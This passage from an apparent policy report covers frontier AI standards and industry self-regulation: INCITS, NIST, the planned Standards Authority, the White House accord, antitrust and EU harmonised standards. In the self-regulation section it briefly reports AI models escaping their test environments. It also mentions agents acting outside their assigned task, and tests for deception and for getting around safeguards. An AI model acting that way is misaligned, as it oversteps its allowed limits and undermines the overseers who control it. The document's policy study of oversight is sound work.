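A project that began in June 2026 may fill part of this gap. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited companies, officials, academics and civil society to work on INCITS 594202x, *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*. The project's number is 594, and "202x" stands for the publication year, which is not yet known. INCITS is an ANSI-accredited body for information technology standards, and its AI committee also prepares American positions for SC 42.

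The framework is to cover the most advanced general-purpose AI systems and the whole process of managing their risks to public safety and security. ANSI gives advanced cyber and biological threats as examples. The framework's scope is therefore much narrower than ISO/IEC 42001's and close to that of the companies' own frameworks.

ANSI did not name the project's proposer. The most visible supporter is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, endorsed the project in ANSI's announcement. The Forum had been arguing for a separate instrument for some time. In its report series on frontier frameworks, it argued that conventional risk management may be inadequate for the most severe risks, partly because developers have to prepare for abilities that no model has yet shown. In *FMF Comments on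 NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), which addressed a planned standard for testing and evaluating AI, the Forum told NIST that the "unique nature" of these risks had produced a new instrument, with far more sophisticated threat modelling than in other AI risk management. Nine months later, the project's title also used the word "unique". This suggests that the Forum influenced the project, but it doesn't prove that the Forum proposed it or is writing the text.

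The project was probably still at an early stage when a conference panel discussed it on 29 July. ANSI (2026) had advertised the panel on 22 June as covering "a newly approved framework" for advanced AI. Six days before that, it had described a framework that participants would develop, so the approval almost certainly refers to the project and not to a finished text. Meserole moderated the panel, with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. ANSI mentioned neither a draft nor a ballot in its summary of the day.

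The panel discussed the difficulties of writing such a standard. Because there are no data on past disasters, the standard has to rely on capability thresholds and models of possible attacks. The text has to be abstract enough to last, and certifiers need a way to judge a system that its developer keeps updating and retraining. According to ANSI, the panel also stressed that risk assessment is an established practice and that much of the work will be fitting AI into existing management systems. This view is more conservative than the Forum's earlier emphasis on a novel instrument. If it prevails, the standard could resemble ISO/IEC 42001 with extra chapters more than a set of limits on models.

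### Faster routes into the formal system

Standards bodies know they are slow. At the conference White covered, David Bell of the British Standards Institution said that AI "is testing the system like nothing else ever has". Several organisations now try to save time by doing some of the work outside the formal procedure.

NIST writes a "zero draft" before a standards body begins work. It first asks the public which topics deserve priority and what a standard on them should contain. For each topic it selects, it publishes a concept paper and then a draft, revises the draft after further comments, and submits it to a standards body as a proposal. The first of these drafts, on public documentation for AI systems, came out in July 2026 and was open for comment until 16 September, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026).

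Anyone may comment on a zero draft, but NIST decides what to change, and there is no balanced committee, vote or right of appeal. Those protections apply once a standards body takes over, but by then the document's structure is in place and participants may find it hard to start again. A zero draft also saves time only in the drafting stages, since the ballots take as long as before.

NIST can also issue guidance without going through a standards body. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency plans to update its guide to handling computer security incidents to cover AI. A separate document would offer voluntary principles for cases in which capable agents act outside their assigned task during training or testing. The plans came out of a workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST's AI centre also arranges voluntary agreements with developers for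 access to models before release, a task NIST (2026) listed in March. The agency may therefore know more about frontier systems than many standards committees do. But agency guidance lacks the formal consensus of a standard, and a later administration can change it.

OpenAI helped to found the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, Appia will turn international standards and established frameworks into open, modular specifications whose requirements an outside assessor can check. If a standard required "appropriate" testing by independent experts, an Appia specification might list the access they need and the evidence they must keep. A company that builds on another developer's model could then reuse that developer's evidence instead of repeating every check.

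Specifications of this kind can be free to read and quick to revise. The Linux Foundation's general model for them lets software developers propose changes with the tools they already use, and offers an optional path to formal adoption through JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee. At first, the specifications lack a vote by countries and ANSI's guarantee of balance. OpenAI, a founder, describes no rule that would stop the companies under assessment from shaping the criteria. That may be tolerable while the specifications remain optional, but it would matter a lot if a regulator began to rely on them.

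The National Electrical Manufacturers Association, an American trade association, uses what ANSI describes as a "sandbox" for standards. The association publishes provisional technical guidance early, with a timetable and process for reaching full consensus later. Users can start work sooner, but they risk building on guidance that changes in the later vote.

All these routes speed up the writing of a standard. At ANSI's 2026 summit, the heads of five standards organisations pointed out that the market often takes far longer to adopt a standard than a committee takes to write it. They recommended publishing training, certification and digital tools alongside the text. Appia is meant to fill roughly this gap.

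### Do standards move the leaders?

O'Keefe and colleagues describe how American safety standards often become law in four steps. Informal networks of industry experts converge on good practices. Private standards bodies turn some of these practices into standards. Legislators or regulators then incorporate suitable standards into law. International bodies such as ISO align the results across countries. O'Keefe and colleagues are mainly describing current practice, since American law and policy prefer private standards to government-written ones.

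They see benefits even without the third step. A standard gives the public a minimum to judge a developer against, and special antitrust protection for standard-setting lets rival laboratories cooperate on safety at less legal risk. But they warn that industry employees dominate many committees and that a standard can cost hundreds of dollars to read. They therefore suggest investigating a new body for advanced AI, which would take several years to build. It would publish its standards for free, update them very quickly, and state honestly how much each one reduces the worst risks.

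Peter Cihon, who had written an early report on AI standards in 2019, welcomed the essay in its comments but argued that standards have difficulty influencing "the vanguard". The most advanced companies develop good practices, and standards then spread these practices to everyone else, which raises the minimum. This is a problem for the most dangerous systems, because the behaviour of the leading companies matters most. Cihon thought the problem could be overcome, but only by using standards in an unusual way. He also supported a dedicated body and suggested using the Joint Development Foundation, an affiliate of the Linux Foundation. Another commenter went further and feared that standards would slow the most responsible developers while a careless one ignored them and won the race.

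The INCITS project follows the first two steps closely. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* exists to refine the idea of a framework and establish best practices for it, and the Forum has called the twelve published frameworks a sign of "growing industry consensus". INCITS then took up the subject. The order changed after that, because California passed SB 53 in 2025, before there was any frontier standard to incorporate. The law requires large developers to explain how they take national and international standards into account, so a finished INCITS standard could gain some legal weight there without a new statute.

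ANSI could also submit the finished text to JTC 1 for adoption as an international standard, under a fast-track procedure that starts at the enquiry ballot. This would skip the years of drafting, but dozens of countries would be voting on a text that Americans had written, and some might well vote against it.

Cihon's objection fits the project better than the four-step path does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have capability thresholds, so a standard based on their practice would require little change from them. Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, whose frameworks had no such thresholds in METR's comparison, would have to change more, and the Seoul signatories that had published no framework would have to change the most. But most of those signatories are outside the United States, where a voluntary American standard has little force until other countries adopt it.

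The standard could change a leading company's policy in one way. Anthropic's policy no longer has a cyber category, and cyber threats are one of ANSI's two examples of what the framework should address. If the final text required a capability threshold for every risk in its scope, Anthropic would have to restore the category to claim conformity. That requirement would come from its competitors' practice, so a standard can push one leading company to match another even if it can't push all of them beyond what any has yet done.

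Whether that happens depends on how specific the committee makes the requirements. A requirement to "consider" cyber risk would last for years but change almost nothing at Anthropic. A requirement based on a particular simulated attack would have a real effect but could soon be out of date, since Claude Mythos Preview has already completed one such attack in some of its attempts. If INCITS took the three years that are usual at ISO, it would publish in the middle of 2029. The standard could require developers to set and test thresholds, and leave the tests themselves to a separate document that experts can revise every few months. That document would need rules on who may change it, because otherwise developers could loosen the tests whenever a new model came close to failing.

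## Industry self-regulation and what it needs in order to work

The committee writing the INCITS standard can describe good practice, but it has no inspectors and no power over developers that ignore it. Companies that want common rules followed before a legislature acts have to enforce them on one another.

Industry self-regulation means that companies set rules for their own conduct through a self-regulatory organisation, which they run or fund and which may also enforce the rules. A frontier safety framework is not self-regulation in this sense, because it applies only to the company that wrote it.

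Self-regulatory bodies take three main forms. A club without sanctions publishes rules and relies on example and peer pressure. A club with sanctions can fine or expel members, so it also needs a way to find out who is breaking the rules. A supervised club answers to a state regulator, which approves its rules, hears appeals and can step in when the club fails to act. The distinctions can blur, since members will soon treat a club that never uses its power to expel as one without sanctions.

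### The free-rider problem

The usual objection to a club without sanctions is that members will enjoy the benefits and skip the work. The argument has four premises:

1. Members share a reputation, so an accident at one company leads customers and legislators to distrust them all.
2. Safeguards cost money and time, and each company pays for its own.
3. Outsiders cannot tell a careful member from a careless one.
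4. Nobody punishes a member that cheats.

If all four hold, each company does better by cheating, although they all do worse when everybody cheats.

Suppose, for example, that ten developers form a club, and that a proper safety programme costs each of them $10 million a year. Each programme prevents $30 million in expected losses from lost customers and harsher laws. Because the public judges the industry as a whole, the ten companies share that benefit equally, at $3 million each.

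| Situation | Benefit to the company | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten comply | $30m | $10m | $20m |
| Nine comply: each of the nine | $27m | $10m | $17m |
| Nine comply: the one that cheats | $27m | $0 | $27m |
| Nobody complies | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A company that cheats saves $10 million and loses only $3 million, so it gains $7 million whatever the others do. If all ten companies cheat, each ends up with nothing instead of $20 million.

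The club could work under different assumptions. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, a fine has to exceed $14 million to outweigh the $7 million gained by cheating. Expulsion could also deter cheating. A cheat with an even chance of losing the whole $27 million can expect $13.5 million, which is less than the $20 million it would get by complying. But an expelled company loses the benefit only if the public distinguishes members from non-members, and under the first premise it doesn't. If customers could recognise a careful company and gave it extra business worth more than $7 million, the club would need no penalties.

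The number of companies also matters. If there were three companies in the example, each would receive $10 million of the benefit from its own programme, which exactly covers the cost. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so the temptation to cheat may be weaker than in an industry with hundreds of members.

The premises fit AI unevenly. AI developers do seem to share a reputation. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's monthly summary, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September 2026 that models had escaped their test environments. California's governor responded with an order to speed up independent oversight of AI companies in general. The second premise probably understates the problem, because a developer that spends longer on safety can also lose its lead. The third is weaker than in many industries because outside groups test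 some models and publish comparisons of the results, though they usually depend on the developer for access.

### Chemicals: fewer accidents but more pollution

The best-studied case of a club without sanctions is Responsible Care, a program of the American chemical industry. The industry's main US trade association introduced it after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Every member had to adopt its codes on pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. Through the 1990s, though, members reported on their own progress, and the association did not require outside checks.

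King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. They used legally required reports of toxic emissions from about 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996, and compared each plant's emissions with what would be expected for its size and line of business. Members of the program started out dirtier than comparable companies and then improved more slowly. The trade association that ran the program had not expelled anyone for breaking its codes.

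One possible explanation is that companies with bad records had the most to gain from a shared badge. This would make a simple comparison between members and non-members misleading, so later work tried to correct for it. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and adjusted for companies' choice to join. It estimated that Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. This is a large difference, given that pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year.

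The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that Responsible Care prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69% reduction, implying a fall from roughly 4.3 to 1.3. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because accidents are rare and the estimate depends on the statistical correction.

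The contrast may arise because different people bear the harm. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. A company therefore has its own reasons to prevent explosions, and the codes may have helped mainly by spreading knowledge of how to do so. If the same is true of AI, a club without sanctions might do reasonably well at stopping thieves from copying model weights, which are a developer's most valuable asset, but it would probably do worse at stopping customers from using a model to harm other people.

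### ISO 14001: a weak sanction with some effect

ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, likewise sets no limit on how much a plant may pollute. Unlike early Responsible Care, it requires a company seeking a certificate to let an outside auditor check its system, and the company can lose the certificate if it fails the audit.

Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, two political scientists, call ISO 14001's enforcement a "weak sword" because it relies on outside audits alone. A strong sword would also include publication of the audit findings and punishment by the programme's sponsor. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), they examined about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), a study of more than 3,000 facilities under the US Clean Air Act, found that certified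 plants reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones.

Certified companies may have been better managed to begin with. Potoski and Prakash tried to correct for this statistically, but no such correction is perfect. Their explanation is that customers and regulators can recognise members by their certificates, which undermines the third premise of the free-rider argument. ISO 14001 also operated alongside the Clean Air Act, which already limited emissions and required plants to report them. Most countries have no such law on frontier risks to support ISO/IEC 42001, so the results for ISO 14001 may not carry over to it.

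### Nuclear power: peers with a regulator behind them

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the sociologist Joseph Rees describes how INPO worked. The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end nuclear power for all of them.

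INPO is an industry body, but it is much more intrusive than Responsible Care was. Every American nuclear operator is a member. Teams that include staff from other operators inspect each plant about every two years and rate it. At a private meeting, the chief executives learn how their plants rank, so those whose plants do poorly have to face their peers. The ratings also affect what an operator pays for insurance.

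Over the 1980s, unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble at a reactor, fell from about seven per reactor a year to fewer than two. This evidence is less conclusive than the chemical studies because every operator joined INPO, which leaves no comparison group, and the government tightened its own rules over the same period.

One of Rees's cases shows the limits of peer pressure. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the owner's board that its management had failed, and the company's top executives left. Rees calls the regulator the "gorilla in the closet". INPO could get operators to comply largely because they knew that the government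 might act if they didn't.

INPO also had advantages that an AI body would lack. In the 1980s most operators were local monopolies, so they lost little by showing each other their mistakes. Reactor designs changed slowly, and an inspector's experience at one plant was useful at the next.

### Finance: a private body with public powers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokerage firms, is the model that AI companies mention most. FINRA writes and enforces rules, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses professionals and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Its members' fees pay for it, and it oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 brokers.

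FINRA depends on the state in two ways. The law generally requires brokerage firms that deal with the public to join, so a firm can't avoid the rules by leaving. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, also approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. It is debatable whether FINRA counts as self-regulation, since membership is hardly voluntary.

The SEC's review is also a legal safeguard. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, until the SEC reviewed the decision. The court thought the Constitution probably does not let a private body put a company out of business under federal law without government review.

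A self-regulator with strong powers may still not get good results. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's register and found that 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of the advisers caught in misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found work in the industry again within a year. It is hard to say whether FINRA reduces misconduct overall, because there is no comparable American market without it.

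### The AI bodies

The Frontier Model Forum, whose director endorsed the INCITS project, is the oldest of the AI bodies. In Google's July 2023 launch announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he expected it to play "a vital role in coordinating best practices and sharing research". Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum treats information-sharing as central to its work, and members tell each other what they have learned about risks and how to reduce them.

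Access Partnership's *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic launch industry body for advanced AI* lists the Forum's entry conditions as a strong commitment to safety, shown in technical work and in how the company is organised, and participation in joint projects. But the Forum has no known inspectors or fines and has not publicly expelled anyone. This lack of sanctions matters less for sharing information than for enforcing rules, because a company that warns its rivals about a new way of attacking models gives up little and can expect useful warnings in return.

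**Hassabis's proposal.** On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis called for something stronger in an essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He was then chief executive of Google DeepMind. According to The National, he gave up running Google's AI efforts in August and is now the company's chair. Deutscher (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*, describes how the new body would work:

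- It would test models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for deception and attempts to get around safeguards.
- It would update its tests every quarter at first, and perhaps more often later.
- Developers could submit a model for review 30 days before its general release. This would be voluntary until the tests had proved themselves, after which it could become compulsory.
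- Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on the board.
- The industry would provide most of the money, computing power and staff.

The body would also use capability tests to decide which models count as "frontier", as Fortune (2026) reported. Hassabis wanted it to be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

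Hassabis modelled the proposal on FINRA, and Fortune cites a Bloomberg report that the SEC would oversee it. The SEC has explicit statutory power to delegate authority to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission has a similar relationship with the National Futures Association, although Fortune describes the SEC as the only federal agency with such power. Both agencies' powers concern financial markets, so Congress would probably have to pass a law before any agency could make membership compulsory for AI developers.

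Amodei preferred a government agency. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) compares his proposed agency, which could block a model's release from the first day, to the Federal Aviation Administration. A voluntary start is easier to set up, but the developers most in need of a review could decline it. The delay is also a drawback. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) quotes David Robinson, a former leader on OpenAI's safety team, as saying that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks".

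OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

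The most detailed account of that report is in Chinese, by Li Jia (李佳), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The Authority would support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, accredit outside auditors and clarify how developers should carry out promises they have already made. The working group had discussed possible leaders, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, but had not yet approached everyone on its list.

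Several basic matters were still open in September:

- The working group had not decided whether the Authority would run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already tests frontier models, but some members of the group doubted that it had enough resources.
- The rules for membership were undecided. The group did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of evaluations, although their models could come into scope later if they became capable enough.
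- The companies had not set out any powers of enforcement, as Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, points out.

The companies originally wanted federal backing. By Li's account, the White House considered a public-private regulator and even drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The plan therefore follows FINRA's form but lacks compulsory membership and a supervising agency, the two features that depend on the state.

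One news aggregator reported in October that the Authority had launched, but this remains unconfirmed. As of early December 2026, the Authority is best regarded as a plan.

**The White House accord.** President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It is 308 words long. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of control that each company training and deploying frontier models should have:

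1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports from both and makes sure that the company acts on them.

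This arrangement is familiar from banks and other listed companies. It lets a safety team that finds a serious fault reach directors who are not trying to meet a launch date. But the National Law Review notes that the accord has no penalties, names no agency to supervise it and does not require companies to publish the audits. It also doesn't define who qualifies as an independent auditor. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* finds that the commitments don't go much further than frontier developers' earlier promises. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had recently offered outside evaluators "employee-like access".

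The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force on deadlines for the auditor, the board review and other items. The dates below come from the White House statement that CNA reported, except the one for roadmaps, which comes from The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

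| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 December 2026 | Draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for controls in place |
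| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates are in an awkward order. The auditors are to start as much as a month before the minimum standards have to exist, and each company sets those standards for itself. The board committee may review compliance on the day the standards come into force, when there is almost no record to examine.

The accord could still lead to firmer requirements, since its text says that codifying the steps in law may make sense over time. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It has commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models. The first audits and board reviews could therefore inform the task force's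 advice, if the companies share them.

### Why antitrust law matters

Competition law treats agreements between rivals with suspicion because agreeing to produce less, or to improve products more slowly, can harm customers. An agreement to delay dangerous models is a restriction of this kind, whatever its motive. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to let frontier developers coordinate on safety. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new rules, because the result could protect leading companies from competition.

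The Center for AI Safety reports a lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. A good motive may not be a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

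Technical standards usually carry less antitrust risk, but companies can abuse them to shut out rivals too. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down a proposal to allow plastic conduit. The Supreme Court let a plastic conduit manufacturer's antitrust claim against them stand. The special protection for standard-setting that O'Keefe and colleagues mention reduces the risk for the standards body but does not cover the companies that take part.

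This creates a difficulty for the planned Authority, which needs penalties if the free-rider argument is right, but imposing them is risky under antitrust law. A rival could describe its expulsion as a boycott by competitors. Cohere's chief executive has already accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel".

State supervision can reduce the antitrust problem. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against the exchange because it had made its members cut their private wires to a Dallas dealer without giving him a hearing. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court let the exchange fix its members' commissions because the SEC had the power to review them. By going ahead without federal oversight, the Authority loses a source of enforcement and probably this protection.

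The accord may fill part of the gap, since its signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The Center for AI Safety suggests this agreement could work as the waiver Amodei wanted and might be the most important part of the document. The administration would at least find it awkward to prosecute companies for meetings it had encouraged. But a voluntary accord can't change a statute, and private plaintiffs can sue regardless of the administration's views.

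Cooperation that doesn't limit output carries less risk. OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a binding contract to test each other's commercial models for weaknesses, according to Fladgate. Under the reported terms, neither company would have to delay anything, so the deal would be easier to defend than a joint pause. It would resemble INPO's peer inspections on a smaller scale, but would cover only models that customers can already use.

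### What the successes had in common

INPO's record, the effect of ISO 14001 and the fall in chemical accidents are the best evidence that self-regulation can work. In all three cases, a careless company stood to lose something of its own, such as a plant, a certificate or cheaper insurance. Each industry was also subject to binding public law, but such law was not enough by itself, because it also covered chemical pollution, where Responsible Care failed. Two of the three cases had outside inspection. The chemical companies cut accidents without it, probably because they already wanted to avoid them.

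| Body | Outside checks | Cost of breaking the rules | State power behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Not required | None in practice | Environmental and safety law |
| ISO 14001 | Certifier's audit | Loss of the certificate | Environmental law |
| INPO | Inspections with peers | Poor rating, dearer insurance, pressure from other operators | A regulator that can shut plants |
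| FINRA | Examinations | Fines, suspension, expulsion | The SEC |
| Frontier Model Forum | None known | None known | None of its own |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Third-party tests, accredited auditors | Not decided | None planned |
| White House accord | Auditor hired by the company | None stated | None yet |

The AI bodies are furthest along on outside checks, although these exist mostly on paper, and weakest on penalties. Public embarrassment and lost customers may partly substitute for penalties. Investors might also reward caution, since Anthropic's shares rose about 9% on the day it announced its training delay (Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*). But one day's trading is weak evidence, and the company had gone public only weeks earlier.

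Of the things the Authority lacks, state power is the hardest for the companies to supply themselves. A statute such as SB 53 applies to some of the same developers, but it does not require them to join the Authority or follow its rules. Amodei, whose company is helping to plan the Authority, evidently doesn't expect it to be enough, because on 30 November he called for mandatory risk assessments, and for government-approved tests and outside audits that could block a model's deployment.

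Without a new law, the Authority could copy INPO more easily than FINRA. It could rate developers after inspections by independent experts and encourage insurers and large customers to consider the ratings. A low rating would then cost a developer money even if the Authority had no power to fine it. The Authority would have to let each insurer and customer decide for itself, because an agreement among rivals to cut off a competitor would raise the antitrust problem again. It would also have to inspect Meta and the open-source developers, or the companies it rated would still share a reputation with companies it had never examined.

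## How European law gives standards and codes legal effect

The European Union has a way to put public authority behind privately written rules, which the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI lacks. Since 1985, many EU product laws have set only essential requirements, such as that a machine must not injure its user, and left the technical detail to standards bodies. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, uses this method for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. For the most capable general-purpose models, it relies for now on a code of practice, which has a weaker legal effect.

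### From a request to a presumption

A European standard acquires legal effect in six steps:

1. The European Commission asks the standards bodies to write standards on particular requirements of a law.
2. A committee of experts drafts the text. For AI this is JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, whose members are Europe's national standards organisations.
3. The national organisations put the draft out for public enquiry, collect comments and vote on it.
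4. The committee revises the draft, and the national organisations vote on the final version. Companies can influence the text but have no vote.
5. The Commission checks the standard against its request. If it is satisfied, it adopts a decision that cites the standard's number and title in the EU's Official Journal.
6. From then on, under Article 40 of the AI Act, following the standard brings the presumption of conformity.

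The European Commission requested AI standards in May 2023 and amended the request in January 2025, after the Act had passed. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists the ten areas the request covers, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the blogger adamleonsmith counts 17 outside organisations that may comment on JTC 21's drafts, including the European Trade Union Confederation and the consumer group ANEC.

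The presumption of conformity changes what each side has to prove. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Article 10 of the Act requires its training data to be "sufficiently representative", and an inspector doubts that they are. If there is no cited standard on data quality, the company has to persuade the inspector that its own interpretation of "sufficiently" is right. If there is one, the company can show that it carried out the checks in the standard, and the inspector then has to show either that it did not or that the standard itself is defective. The EU's Court of Justice described these two ways of attacking the presumption in *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024).

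A company that relies on a cited standard is presumed to comply with the Act, but that presumption can fail. The Commission slightly overstated its effect when it described such companies as "automatically deemed compliant" in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Each cited AI standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements, and the presumption covers only the requirements in that annex. If a member state or the European Parliament objects to a standard, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

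### When the standards bodies fail

Article 41 lets the Commission write the technical detail itself, in documents the Act calls common specifications. It may do this only if it has already asked for a standard and the standards bodies refused, missed the deadline, or produced a text that did not match the request or dealt too weakly with fundamental rights. Even then, the Commission has to wait if it expects to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable time.

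A provider that follows a common specification gains the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. Both are formally optional, but a common specification is more binding because a provider that ignores it has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent to the Commission's. A provider that ignores a harmonised standard only has to show that it meets the Act.

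The Commission has adopted common specifications for medical products, including HIV tests, but is not known to have adopted any under the AI Act. It arguably had grounds to do so, because the standards bodies missed its original April 2025 deadline for the AI standards. But writing the specifications would have required the technical expertise that the Commission had relied on the standards bodies to provide.

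### EN 18286, the first cited AI standard

EN 18286 is the first standard to complete all six steps under the AI Act. It sets requirements for a quality management system, meaning the procedures and records a company uses to control how it develops and maintains its products.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests AI standards |
| 30 October 2025 | The draft goes out for public enquiry |
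| June or July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC approve the standard |
| 14 October 2026 | The standard takes effect as a harmonised standard |
| 2 December 2027 | The duty it supports begins to apply |

The enquiry date comes from *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a briefing by the law firm CMS. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* puts the approval in June, while Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, gives 12 July as the date of adoption. These may be two steps, the members' approval and the formal issue of the standard. The database also gives 14 October as the date the standard became applicable, following the publication of Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

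The process took about three years and five months from the request, even though CEN and CENELEC had tried to speed it up. In October 2025 their governing boards allowed delayed AI standards to skip the final vote and be published after a successful enquiry.

EN 18286 covers Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, states that providers that implement the standard gain a presumption of conformity with that article. However, Article 40, as lawmakers adopted it in 2024, attached the presumption for high-risk systems to the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and a recital in the European Commission's revised request mentions only Articles 9 to 15. Article 17 is in the next part of the Act, on the duties of providers. Most companies will probably take Arthur Cox's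 view, but a provider in a dispute might have to defend it.

The standard gives no presumption of conformity with Articles 9 to 15 themselves. These apply to the AI system and cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. CEN-CENELEC's announcement mentions that EN 18286 addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity, but the standard does this by requiring the company to have procedures for them. The maker of the hiring software could have an excellent procedure for checking its data, follow EN 18286 fully, and still break Article 10 because the data are bad.

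A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gets no presumption of conformity with the AI Act from it, because the Commission has not cited that standard. CEN-CENELEC's enquiry draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), has an annex comparing it with ISO/IEC 42001, which should let certified companies reuse some of their work. Another annex covers estimating the risk to the people a system affects. The AI Act, unlike ISO/IEC 42001, requires a company to protect health, safety and fundamental rights regardless of how much risk the company is willing to accept.

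EN 18286 changes little for now, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* claims that it "changes everything". Lawmakers postponed Article 17 in July 2026, so until December 2027 at the earliest, a provider can gain only a presumption, by following the standard, that it meets a duty that does not yet apply. The standard is more useful as preparation, because a company that starts now can find the gaps in its procedures before an inspector does.

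### The code for the most capable models

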